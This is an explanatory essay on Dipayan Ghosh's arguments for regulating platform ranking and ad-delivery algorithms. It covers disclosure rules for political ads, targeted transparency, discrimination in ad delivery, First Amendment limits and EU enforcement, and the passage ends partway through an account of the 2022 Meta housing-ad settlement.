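# Dipayan Ghosh on algorithmic accountability, transparency and the regulation of AI systems

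## Who Dipayan Ghosh is and why he wants algorithms regulated

Dipayan Ghosh is a computer scientist and technology policy writer who argues that governments should regulate the algorithms that companies such as Facebook and Google use to rank content and deliver advertising. A ranking algorithm orders posts, search results or advertisements by predicted relevance or engagement. Ghosh often writes about algorithmic transparency and algorithmic accountability. Transparency means disclosing what an algorithm is designed to do, what data it uses and what effects it has, but not necessarily its source code. Accountability goes further by requiring the company to answer to someone outside it for what the algorithm does, with consequences if the answer is inadequate. Ghosh developed most of his proposals between 2018 and 2021, often with co-authors and with the platforms of those years in mind.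 The AI he discussed was mostly narrow machine learning for ranking, credit decisions and ad targeting.

Ghosh's doctoral thesis at Cornell already dealt with incentives, examining the economic conditions under which companies and consumers adopt strong privacy standards, according to the University of Connecticut's profile *Dipayan P. Ghosh*. In *Going Public on Privacy*, by the trade journalist John Eggerton, he described the approach as a game between a consumer and a company, each trying to get the most value. The policy problem is to find conditions under which both choose privacy and neither gains by changing course alone. Sensible regulation and user education could help create those conditions.

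He went from Cornell to the Obama White House in 2014, according to TIME's *Dipayan Ghosh and Ben Scott*, or in 2013, according to the partisan watchdog site InfluenceWatch. There he worked on a review of big data led by the presidential adviser John Podesta. Civil rights groups pressed the reviewers on algorithmic discrimination, and he remembered one case in particular. Boston collected pothole reports from residents' phones through an app called Street Bump, which unintentionally directed repairs to richer, younger neighbourhoods until the people running it corrected for the skew.

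Ghosh then advised Facebook on privacy and public policy from 2015 to 2017, according to InfluenceWatch, though Jackson, who interviewed him in 2018, writes in *Forum Q&A* that he left shortly after the 2016 election. At the start of his fellowship at New America, a Washington think tank, he still praised the company, telling Eggerton that it had "shown great leadership" on privacy and was moving in the right direction on fake news. Within a year or so he was describing Facebook's business model as the root of the problem. He had also consulted on Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, as had his co-author Ben Scott, a former State Department adviser, according to Harvard Magazine's *Dipayan Ghosh on how Russia hacked its way into our politics*. This background is relevant to their account of the election, although that account puts surprisingly little weight on Russia.

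In 2018 he joined Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics. He later co-directed the Digital Platforms & Democracy Project at the Harvard Kennedy School and lectured at Harvard Law School. *Dipayan Ghosh*, a contributor page on Tech Policy Press, places the project at another Kennedy School centre, Mossavar-Rahmani. These biographies are undated, so they do not show which post, if any, he holds in late 2026.

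Ghosh published his main writings within a few years. He and Scott published *#DigitalDeceit* in January 2018 and a sequel with policy proposals later that year. His book *Terms of Disservice* appeared on 16 June 2020, and *Utilities for Democracy*, written with the political theorist Josh Simons, followed two months later. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dipayan Ghosh* page also lists two policy memos, one on foreign disinformation (April 2020) and one on American leadership in global AI regulation (June 2021).

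### How a platform decides what comes first

Every ranking system starts with far more material than anyone could look at. A typical Facebook user has several thousand stories waiting at any moment, write Simons and Ghosh (2020), in *Utilities for Democracy*; they call this stock the inventory. Hundreds of machine-learning models go through it, and each predicts something quite specific, such as the probability that this user will click on a story, like it or share it. The system combines the predictions and sorts the stories from most to least likely to engage that person. Other models, which Facebook calls integrity algorithms, predict whether a post is hate speech or is false, and push it far down the list if so. (Simons was a visiting researcher in Facebook's Responsible AI team at the time, which the paper discloses.)

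Simons and Ghosh do not give the rule that combines the predictions. The simplest possible version is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p(click) + w₂ × p(share) + …

Each p is a model's estimate and each w is a weight that the company picks. Suppose post A has a 10 per cent chance of a click and a 1 per cent chance of a share, while post B has 6 per cent and 3 per cent. If clicks and shares count equally, A ranks higher, by 0.11 to 0.09. If a share counts five times as much as a click, B ranks higher, by 0.21 to 0.15. The company has changed the ranking without anyone there looking at either post. This is roughly what Simons and Ghosh mean when they write that algorithms change the point at which humans exercise control, so that the people who design the system matter much more than the moderators who judge individual posts.

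Search works the same way, but with far more items to rank. In Simons and Ghosh's example, a Google search for "home" returned 23,790,000,000 results. Google estimates each page's relevance from many inputs, including PageRank, a measure based on the links between pages, and lists the pages in order. That order greatly affects which pages people visit. Simons and Ghosh cite a study in which 95 per cent of traffic went to the first page of results and 33 per cent to the first result alone.

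An advertising system chooses among the ads whose target audience includes the user. It uses a model, usually written p(click), to estimate the probability that the user will click on each ad, and it uses these estimates to decide which ad to show. The advertiser sets the limits of the audience, and the platform chooses who sees the ad within those limits. Simons and Ghosh argue that the platform's choice, called ad delivery, does more to determine who sees what than the advertiser's instructions do. Bids also affect which ad appears, because ad exchanges auction space to the highest bidder in real time.

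### The argument from the business model

Ghosh's case for regulation is a causal argument. Put together from *#DigitalDeceit* and his interviews, it runs as follows.

1. Platforms earn their revenue by holding people's attention and selling access to it.
2. To do this well, they collect as much data as they can about behaviour, and use it to predict what will hold each person.
3. Their ranking and advertising algorithms therefore optimise for engagement.
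4. Disinformation operators want engagement too, and they use the same tools as any other advertiser, so their success also earns the platform money.
5. Removing particular bad actors leaves all of this in place, so a remedy has to reach the business model.

The first two premises are the least contested. Ghosh told Andy Fitch, in the interview *Their Understanding of Who We Are*, that attention and personal data are a currency that users pay without noticing. His example was the Facebook pixel, an invisible object that publishers put on their pages. When a reader opens an article there, Facebook learns which article it was, when they visited and for how long. Publishers accept this because they can then advertise to those readers through Facebook.

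*#DigitalDeceit* (Ghosh and Scott, 2018) is mostly about the fourth premise. Ghosh and Scott go through the digital marketing industry's tools one by one and consider how a propagandist could use each. For instance, an advertiser can upload the email addresses of its 5,000 best customers, and Facebook might find 50,000 more people who resemble them. Advertisers test thousands of variations of a message a day and keep what works. Social media management software can release a prepared campaign the moment a chosen event occurs. These practices are legal and ordinary. Russian agents reached more than 125 million Facebook users around the 2016 election, and Ghosh told Jackson that any digital marketing professional could have done what they did.

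The paper's most interesting point is that each ad campaign gives the platform data on which people respond to which messages, and the platform uses that data to target the next campaign of the same kind. A clumsy disinformation campaign can therefore succeed because better ones, or domestic political ads in the same style, have already trained the system. If that is right, catching the Russians changes little. Ghosh and Scott add that domestic actors distribute most disinformation in America and that the First Amendment protects much of it, so deleting it is both futile and legally doubtful.

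The paper's description of what the tools can do is detailed and mostly convincing. But the paper is a market analysis and does not measure any effect on people's opinions. The figure of 125 million counts the people reached, without showing how many were persuaded. Some of the claims are also forecasts. The two write that if disinformation campaigns are not using management software yet, it is only a matter of time.

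The alignment of interests at the centre of the paper's argument holds for advertising and feeds, but much less for search. "Black hat" optimisers trick Google into ranking poor pages highly. A week after the 2016 election, the top news result for "final election results" was an obscure blog claiming that Donald Trump had won the popular vote. Ghosh and Scott concede that Google and these manipulators share virtually no interests, because distorted results damage the product and send users elsewhere. Google would therefore have a commercial reason to fight this kind of disinformation even without a regulator.

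Ghosh told Fitch that relying on moderators and detection software means setting a machine built for profit against one built for moderation, and he expects profit to win. He also said that Facebook and YouTube could "without a doubt" make their algorithms less prone to reinforcing bias. The dispute is therefore about what would persuade them to do it. Someone who thinks that public pressure or a narrow rule could persuade them has no need to go after the business model. Ghosh thinks that firms without serious competitors can ignore the pressure, so his remedies combine privacy rights and transparency with competition policy.

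### Does engagement ranking do political harm?

All of this assumes that optimising for engagement damages politics, which is the weakest part of the argument. The assumption contains two claims that are easily confused: that engagement ranking shows people more divisive or false material, and that this material changes what they think. Ghosh and Scott had almost no experiments to draw on in 2018, but there are now several.

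On the first claim, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for about 800 users with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 per cent of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the most recent posts, and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38 per cent. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose. This is good evidence for Ghosh because it separates what people click on from what they say they want.

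The largest test of Ghosh's second claim found evidence against it. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the 2020 American election. From a sample of more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, they moved a randomly chosen group to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, as the business-model argument predicts, but their political polarisation and knowledge did not measurably change. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less uncivil content but about two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, so engagement ranking, as Facebook ran it that autumn, was apparently limiting some bad material.

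The qualification "as Facebook ran it that autumn" matters because Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, as Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?*. They found that the share of misinformation in what users viewed fell by at least 24 per cent while the changes were in force, so the ordinary algorithm might have compared worse. The finding is awkward for both sides because it weakens the reassuring result but also shows a platform substantially reducing misinformation, for at least a few months, without changing its business model.

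Later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects on attitudes. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension, so they needed no permission from the company. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, they used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. Seeing less of this material made people warmer towards the opposing party, and seeing more made them colder, by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale in each case. The shift is small, but so was the length of the experiment. The results show that the order of posts can affect how partisans feel about each other, but not how much hostility the pursuit of engagement adds by itself.

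Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, came closer to that question. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithm became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. Users who switched it off did not move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they switched it off. This may partly explain the 2020 result, because nearly everyone in the Meta study had already spent years with an algorithmic feed, and turning it off could not undo that. Affective polarisation (dislike of the other party) did not change in either direction. The findings would also support Ghosh's causal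 account only if X's algorithm favoured conservative posts because they drew engagement, which is unclear.

These studies all concern feeds, but *#DigitalDeceit* regards targeted advertising as the propagandist's most important tool, and the evidence supports that view less well. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks, in a sample of about 37,000 people on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram. They detected no effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates. Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election*, studied the Russian campaign itself by linking survey answers to Twitter feeds.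 They found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and they found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. That study was observational and covered only Twitter, and neither study could detect a slow effect on a whole society or a small one in a very close election.

The claim that the business model is the root cause of America's political troubles goes well beyond the evidence. The evidence does support a weaker claim, that ranking changes what people see, sometimes for the worse, and that on at least one platform it has shifted political opinions. By 2020 Ghosh had a second argument that does not depend on this evidence. He and Simons wrote that one company's unilateral control over so much of public debate is objectionable in a democracy, whatever its algorithms do.

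## What platforms should disclose about ranking and advertising, and to whom

Ghosh's most detailed disclosure proposals concern political advertising, where American law had an obvious gap. A political ad on television has to name whoever paid for it, but in 2014 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) decided that online ads were too small to carry the same notice. *Digital Deceit II* (Ghosh and Scott, 2018) reports that candidates spent $1.4 billion on online ads in the 2016 election cycle, about as much as on cable television. Nobody outside the platform companies could count the issue ads that unions, corporations and campaign groups also bought.

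Ghosh and Scott want "outcome parity", meaning stricter rules for online ads than for television ads, so that the public ends up knowing as much about online ads as about television ads. Anyone can watch a television ad and work out roughly who else is seeing it. An online ad appears only to its target audience and then disappears, so a campaign can tell two groups contradictory things with little fear of exposure. Ghosh repeated the argument two months later with Robert Pozen of the MIT Sloan School of Management. In *Americans Deserve to Know Who's Behind Online Political Ads* (Ghosh and Pozen, 2018), they wrote that people should know why an advertiser targeted them, what the sponsor paid and who else might be seeing the ad.

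### What a political ad should reveal

*Digital Deceit II* sets out five requirements.

1. Every political ad in a social media feed carries a conspicuous label, such as a bright red box, that takes up at least 5 to 10 per cent of the ad.
2. Details about the sponsor, the targeting and the audience appear in the ad itself, for instance when the user hovers over it.
3. Platforms put the same details in a public database that journalists and researchers can search and download automatically. It covers every advertiser above a low spending threshold.
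4. Advertisers report their major donors to the election authorities, and give the platform proof of this before buying a second ad.
5. Large platforms verify who their political advertisers are, and take reasonable measures to stop foreign nationals from trying to influence elections.

Scott described the second requirement to Canadian legislators the day after the report came out. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he wanted a small box showing who bought the ad, how much they paid, how many other people had seen it and which demographic features the advertiser had chosen. The box would also show whether the advertiser already had the user's email address or phone number. The written proposal adds the sponsor's disclosed donors, the dates of the campaign and the number of people who engaged with the ad. It also covers "lookalike" audiences built from an advertiser's customer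 list.

One of the Russian ads that Ghosh and Scott reproduce ran on Instagram in April 2016 and targeted people aged 13 and over who were interested in the Tea Party or Donald Trump. It cost 17,306 roubles, or about $297, and received 108,433 impressions and 857 clicks. A box with these details would have shown users a good deal about the targeting but nothing reliable about the sponsor, because the Russian operators were posing as Americans. For this kind of ad the fifth requirement matters most, since the other four depend on the advertiser telling the truth about who it is.

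Ghosh and Scott write that if the only result is a database that few voters ever open, "then we have failed". They expect the pop-up box to make voters more critical. Scott told the legislators that it would have this effect on him, which is plausible but is not evidence about voters in general. The database has a clearer use, which is to find moderation problems that a voter hovering over a single ad could not notice. *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (2022), a study of Facebook, Google and TikTok, found many ads that platforms moderated only after millions of impressions. It also found that platforms flagged some ads but not others with the same content.

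The proposal also depends on deciding which ads are political. The two accept Facebook's 2018 definition, which covered any national legislative issue of public importance, as a good start. But they expect such lists to be hard to maintain across countries and over time, so they think the duties will eventually extend to all ads. They also consider an exemption for activists who spend little and might face persecution if their names became public.

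Facebook, Google and Twitter had already opened voluntary ad archives by then. Ghosh and Pozen still wanted a law because the companies would not all agree on the same reforms, none would volunteer for the fuller list, and nobody could sue them for breaking a promise. Later events support the last point. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Standard for Universal Digital Ad Transparency* describes companies as hostile to researchers who study their ads, and Facebook suspended the accounts of a team at New York University.

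Ghosh, with both co-authors, supported the Honest Ads Act, a bipartisan bill that would have required sponsor notices and a public database. By September 2022, attempts to legislate in Congress had failed, according to Axios' *Transparency issues haunt digital ads ahead of midterms* (2022). That December, the FEC adopted a rule requiring sponsor notices on many paid online political ads. The rule dealt with much of the 2014 problem but did not require platforms to disclose targeting or reach.

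### Bots and automated decisions

Ghosh and Scott endorse what they call a "Blade Runner" law for bots, after the film about androids who pass as human. It would prohibit automated accounts from presenting themselves as people and require either the account's creator or the platform hosting it to label it. Accounts that people run but that post on an automated schedule could face a lighter rule, and users could choose to allow certain kinds of automated traffic. Ghosh and Scott expect the people behind bot armies to switch tactics once labels make bots less effective.

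California passed a narrower law in the same month. It forbids using a bot to deceive Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, and it places the duty on the bot's operator, not the platform. An operator willing to run a large network of secret bots is unlikely to label them, so a law without a duty on platforms mostly affects honest operators. The Campaign Legal Center, a Washington group that works on election law, was more cautious in 2018 and wanted further research before deciding which parts of bot policy belonged to government and which to the companies.

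For algorithms, Ghosh and Scott's report recommends independent audits of automated systems with a high social impact. A team of experts, perhaps with at least one specialist from a federal agency, would examine the training data, look for bias in a system's assumptions and run controlled experiments over time. Ghosh and Scott say explicitly that they do not mean a simple code review. They admit that the idea is untested, and that the outside audits of Facebook's privacy practices under a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission were justly criticized as ineffective. They would strengthen such audits rather than abandon them.

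### Liability for targeted political ads

In October 2020 Ghosh went further than disclosure and said that dominant platforms should be liable for helping to spread political ads to segmented groups of voters, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Should Big Tech Be Setting the Terms of Political Speech?* He was responding to the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, which had asked several experts whether big technology companies should be setting the terms of political speech.

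Under a disclosure duty, the ad and its targeting remain lawful, and the company breaks the law only by withholding the required facts. With liability, the company can be made to pay for spreading an ad it has fully disclosed. This gives it a much stronger reason to stop spreading the ad, but also a reason to refuse legitimate ads that might bring a lawsuit.

In the United States, the first obstacle to such a claim would be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Lawfare explains that this law gives platforms immunity from claims over third-party content, so a person with a complaint has to sue whoever posted it. Some reformers would remove the immunity for advertising. In Techdirt's *It Doesn't Make Sense To Treat Ads The Same As User Generated*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge argues that platforms should bear the same legal risk for ads as print publishers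 do. The SAFE TECH Act, a bill in Congress, proposed an exception to Section 230 for content that platforms are paid to carry, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Fifth Principle for Pragmatic Content Policy*.

Neither change would achieve what Ghosh asked for. The liability Bergmayer proposes is for the content of the ad, and he expressly excludes the tools a platform provides. Ghosh objects to the segmentation, which is one of those tools. If Section 230 did not apply, a candidate could sue a platform over a defamatory ad, but no ordinary legal claim covers showing a lawful ad to 5,000 carefully chosen voters. Congress would have to create one and decide how narrow an audience must be before it counts as segmented.

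Ghosh had reason to doubt that the companies would solve this themselves. When Google announced in November 2019 that it would stop highly targeted political advertising, he responded with the article *Banning Micro-Targeted Political Ads Won't End the Practice* (Ghosh, 2019). But liability is much harder to get right than ad transparency. The introduction to CIGI's *Models for Platform Governance* (2019), an essay collection to which Ghosh did not contribute, rates the regulatory risk of ad transparency as low and that of liability as high.

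### Different information for different audiences

*Digital Deceit II* has little detail on what a platform should disclose about how it ranks ordinary posts. Simons and Ghosh gave more detail in 2020. They called their approach targeted transparency, which means giving each audience the information it can use.

Citizens would get a plain account of how the company's most important algorithms distribute, rank and remove content, and of the principles behind them. They would also get summary statistics on the results. Regulators could ask for the datasets used in training, the outcomes the algorithms learn to predict and the inputs they use. Academic and civil society researchers would get anonymised datasets and technical information, vetted by regulators before release, to check whether a system works as the company claims.

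Platforms could disclose all of this without publishing source code. Simons and Ghosh argue that citizens care about the effects of these systems and not their technical workings. The code alone also does not show what the models have learned from data. When Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, it left out the training data, so outsiders could not reproduce the predictions. One of the most informative parts of the release was a short list of weights, in which a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Twitter could have disclosed those weights without releasing the code.

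A feed that demotes suspected misinformation is a good test of the scheme. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 posts are false. The platform's model demotes 400 posts, of which 240 are false and 160 are accurate, and it misses the other 60 false ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| Audience | What it would learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | That the feed demotes posts which a model predicts to be false, and that it demoted 400 of 10,000 | Which posts these were, and that 160 of them were accurate |
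| Regulators | Which examples trained the model, what it learned to predict and which inputs it uses | The number of mistakes, until someone checks a sample of posts |
| Researchers | Roughly how many demoted posts were accurate, if the data include the posts and the model's decisions | Who wrote the posts, and perhaps the authors' politics |

The outcome the model learns to predict is especially revealing. A model trained on fact-checkers' verdicts will behave differently from one trained on users' complaints, which partisans can file in bulk. Simons and Ghosh mention conservatives' accusation that Facebook's misinformation systems demote their posts disproportionately. Nobody can tell from the total of 400 whether that is true. A researcher might discover that 120 of the 160 mistakes affected one side, but only if the anonymised data still include each author's political side.

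None of this scheme's three parts requires the platform to tell people when it demotes their posts, so someone could lose most of the audience for an accurate post without knowing why.

### Would disclosure help, and could it do harm?

A common objection is that disclosure changes little by itself. Ghosh and his co-authors largely agree. Ghosh and Scott call ad transparency necessary but far from sufficient, and Simons and Ghosh call transparency a means, not an end. Many users also lack the technical knowledge to interpret what platforms publish, according to CNTI's *Enhancing Algorithmic Transparency*, a policy primer from a research centre on news and technology. This weakens the case for the pop-up box and the public explanations more than the case for giving access to regulators and researchers, who can interpret the data. Their findings still need someone with the power to act on them.

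Disclosure could also help manipulators. A publisher of false stories who knew exactly which inputs the misinformation model used could change its posts to avoid demotion. Targeted transparency reduces this risk by giving the technical details to regulators rather than the public. But governments may be manipulators too. CNTI warns of governments that press platforms to make content decisions in their political interest, and wants oversight to be independent of government. Simons and Ghosh would let the same regulators inspect the algorithms and vet the data that researchers receive. A regulator under political control could use its inspections to pressure the company, and its control over the data to keep critics from finding out.

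The privacy objection mainly concerns researchers. Detailed records of what people read and share can identify them even without names, and the data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal came from an academic's Facebook app. But companies can also use privacy as an excuse. Facebook cited privacy when it suspended the New York University team, which was studying ads with data from volunteers. Having a regulator vet the data is a sensible answer to both problems, provided the regulator releases enough detail for useful research.

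### The First Amendment

American courts treat an order to publish information as compelled speech, so the most serious objection to these proposals in the United States is constitutional. Ghosh and Scott acknowledged "significant constitutional questions" about their ad rules but believed the rules would survive in court. Later cases suggest that some parts of the rules would survive, though others might not.

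The duty to name an ad's sponsor has the strongest legal support. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for political ads by eight votes to one in *Citizens United* (2010), the decision that also freed corporations to spend on elections. In *Fool Me Once*, Wood and Ravel (2018) give a reason for such rules, arguing that untraceable online political advertising undermines key democratic values.

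A disclosure duty is harder to defend in court when it falls on the platform instead of the ad's sponsor. Maryland passed a law in 2018 that required websites carrying political ads, including newspapers' sites, to publish details of the buyers and keep records for the state. Google stopped accepting such ads in Maryland. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court blocked the law as it applied to the newspapers that had sued, partly because it burdened publishers who were not themselves campaigning. The court did not decide whether a state could impose the same rules on Facebook.

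Requiring platforms to disclose how they rank content may also conflict with the First Amendment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the amendment strongly protects a company's right to curate its platform. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court accepted that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, later that year, a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

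The second ruling is a problem for the misinformation example. If a state cannot make a company explain what it counts as disinformation, a duty to explain the principles behind demotion looks vulnerable too. Requiring a company to report how many people saw an ad is more factual and should be easier to defend. *Moody* also left open how the Constitution treats feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Engagement ranking, Ghosh's main complaint, comes close to that description, but a company could reply that its integrity algorithms apply editorial standards to the same feed.

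### What European law requires

The European Union has gone much further than the United States. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, contains provisions similar to most of these proposals, though Ghosh's work may not have been their source. Each ad must show on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it and the main reasons this user is seeing it. Very large platforms must also keep a searchable repository of all their ads, with the targeting criteria and the number of people reached, for a year after each ad last ran. Ghosh and Scott had expected this extension to all ads. But the DSA does not require platforms to publish the price of an ad or the sponsor's donors.

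The DSA divides information about ranking among audiences much as Simons and Ghosh suggested. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems to users in plain language. Regulators can demand data and explanations of how the algorithms work. Researchers can apply for internal data on risks to society, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. National authorities vet the researchers and their projects, whereas Simons and Ghosh would have regulators vet the data. Their scheme also leaves out people whose posts are demoted. Under the DSA, a platform that demotes a post for breaking the law or its own rules generally has to tell the author why.

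The European Commission issued the first fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. Two of the three violations involved disclosure. X's ad repository lacked basic information, such as what an ad contained and who had paid for it, and the company obstructed researchers' access to public data. The third violation concerned its blue verification badges. X challenged the decision in court early in 2026. On the day of the fine, the Commission also accepted binding commitments from TikTok to show ads in full in its repository and update it within 24 hours. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data.

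These cases support Ghosh and Pozen's argument for binding rules, because nobody could have fined X for a poor voluntary archive. But enforcement can be slow. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and took two years to reach a decision, far longer than most election campaigns. Requiring disclosure while an ad is running is of limited use to voters if the company can ignore the requirement until well after the vote.

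A separate EU law on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, comes closer to what *Digital Deceit II* proposes. It requires a label and a notice giving the sponsor, the amount spent and the targeting methods, and it restricts targeting with personal data. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU under the law, which they called unworkable. Voters there now see fewer paid political messages on these platforms, but campaigns have lost a cheap way to reach them. The Maryland law had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Platforms can avoid such rules by giving up political ads, but they cannot give up advertising altogether, which is a practical reason to apply disclosure duties to all ads.

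## Checking automated decisions for discrimination

Under rules like these, people can find out who paid for an ad and whom the advertiser wanted to reach, but much less about ad delivery, where the platform itself can introduce discrimination. Simons and Ghosh argue that Facebook's and Google's ad systems reproduce inequalities of gender, race and age even if no advertiser targets a particular group. The algorithm can do this without using traits protected by anti-discrimination law, such as sex and race. A model that estimates how likely someone is to click on an ad learns from records of who clicked on which ads, and those records reflect existing inequalities.

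### How p(click) can discriminate

Suppose a platform has ads for two jobs and can show each user only one of them. Job A pays $80,000 and job B pays $50,000. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Group | Click rate for job A | Click rate for job B | Ad with the higher p(click) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4% | 5% | Job B |
| Men | 6% | 5% | Job A |

If the platform always picks the ad with the higher p(click), every woman sees job B and every man sees job A. With 1,000 people in each group, the women click 50 times and the men 60 times, for a total of 110. If half of each group saw job A and the other half saw job B, the women would click 45 times and the men 55 times, for a total of 100.

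The ranking turns a one-percentage-point difference into complete separation. Forty of the women would have clicked on job A, but none of them sees it. The platform also stops collecting data on how women respond to job A, so the model is unlikely to detect a change in their interests. Real systems rarely split people so cleanly, because they estimate p(click) for each person and also take bids into account.

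Deleting sex from the model's inputs would not help much, because the model can use other facts that correlate with sex, such as the pages someone follows. Ghosh (2019), in *The Commercialization of Decision-Making*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, explains that a model without access to race might infer it from names and addresses. Its engineers may not notice, since the model's output does not show which proxies it used. Research on lending provides good evidence for this. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the economist Jann Spiess and a co-author found that removing race from credit models did not narrow the gap in predicted default rates between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. Removing the ten other factors that correlated most with race narrowed it only slightly.

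In the job example, the platform loses ten clicks, or about 9 per cent, by treating women and men alike. Simons and Ghosh think such a loss is worth accepting. They quote Senator Mark Warner, who said of employment, credit and housing that "a degree of computational inefficiency seems an acceptable cost" for greater fairness. They do not say whether the platform or the advertiser should bear the loss.

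### What audits of ad delivery have found

The main experiment behind their claim is in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), for which Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads. They advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five pictures, and gave every ad the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy. The ads ran at the same time, so they also faced the same competition from other advertisers. At the extremes, the audience was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi jobs. Facebook did not report race, so the team estimated it using public voter records. Among housing ads, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51 to 72 per cent, while the gender split varied little.

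In another test, the team made pictures almost completely transparent, so users saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered ads with invisible "male" pictures to an audience that was about 60 per cent male, compared with about 45 per cent for invisible "female" ones. Users could not have reacted to the pictures, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the pictures and predicting who would be interested.

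This is strong evidence that ad delivery can skew an audience without discriminatory targeting. It is weaker evidence for the rest of Simons and Ghosh's account, because the researchers could not inspect Facebook's training data and did not compare well-paid with badly paid jobs. They also found that an ad's budget can skew its audience independently of p(click). Ads with very low budgets reached audiences that were more than 55 per cent male, while high-budget versions of the same ads reached audiences that were less than 45 per cent male. This is probably because advertisers compete harder for women's attention, which makes it more expensive. A platform could therefore correct its click predictions and still show low-budget job ads mostly to men.

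Ali and colleagues warn that their ads may not be typical, and that a skewed audience is not always unjust. Few people would object if cosmetics ads reached mostly women. Job ads are different, though a platform might reply that it was only finding qualified applicants. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann addressed that reply in 2021 by comparing ads for jobs with similar requirements, such as delivery driving for different companies. They found gender skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which reviews this research, also cites a 2015 finding that women saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs, the closest of these results to Simons and Ghosh's own example.

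The problem persists, and it extends beyond social media. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted to reach equal numbers of women and men, but between April and November 2024 its ads consistently reached more users whom Google had labelled male. The researchers then divided the budget into separate campaigns for users labelled male, labelled female and unlabelled. This reduced the skew and cost less than targeting only the labelled groups.

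### The duty to avoid discrimination

Simons and Ghosh want the law to impose duties of non-discrimination and equal access on the largest platforms. Facebook and Google would have considerable discretion over how to comply, and could try out technical methods with regulators, academics and civil society groups. But they would have to explain to citizens and regulators how their approach promotes justice and equity over time. In some critical areas, they would also have to actively serve marginalised communities. Simons and Ghosh think the Federal Trade Commission could impose many of these obligations under its existing powers.

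In the job example, regulators using their targeted transparency powers would find accurate click records, a model that predicts clicks and a list of inputs that does not include sex. The discrimination shows up only in the results, where no woman saw the ad for the better job, so regulators also need to know who saw each ad. Simons and Ghosh do not include this among the things regulators could request, though the summary statistics they want for the public might cover some of it.

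Breaking down the results by group is hard to reconcile with Ghosh's campaigning for privacy, because someone has to know or guess each user's sex and race. A company that collects less of this data has less to misuse but is also less able to show that it treats people fairly.

Ghosh's Hoover paper gives a broader account of how bias arises. Some comes from training data, which may be wrong, unrepresentative or sorted into badly chosen categories. Some comes from the design of the model, which may rely on proxies, fit the majority better than a minority, or drift as it learns from new behaviour. Ghosh argues that companies have little reason to look for any of these problems if discrimination is profitable and legal.

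Many of these faults are errors that better data or engineering could correct. The job example is harder because the model correctly predicts who will click, and a more accurate model would separate women and men just as thoroughly. This is the best reason for a separate non-discrimination duty, since a duty to use good data would not change the outcome.

Ghosh makes four proposals, in increasing order of political difficulty. The first is federal funding for research on algorithmic bias, and the second is an ethical framework for AI that the government would develop with companies and public-interest groups. The third is outside audits like those he and Scott had recommended, backed by government enforcement. The fourth is "radical" transparency about what goes into these algorithms and what results they produce.

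### The settlement with Meta

The American government tried something close to this duty in 2022, when it sued Meta over housing ads. It was the Justice Department's first case about algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, according to Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* (2022). Meta settled and paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. It also stopped using a "lookalike" tool for housing ads and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

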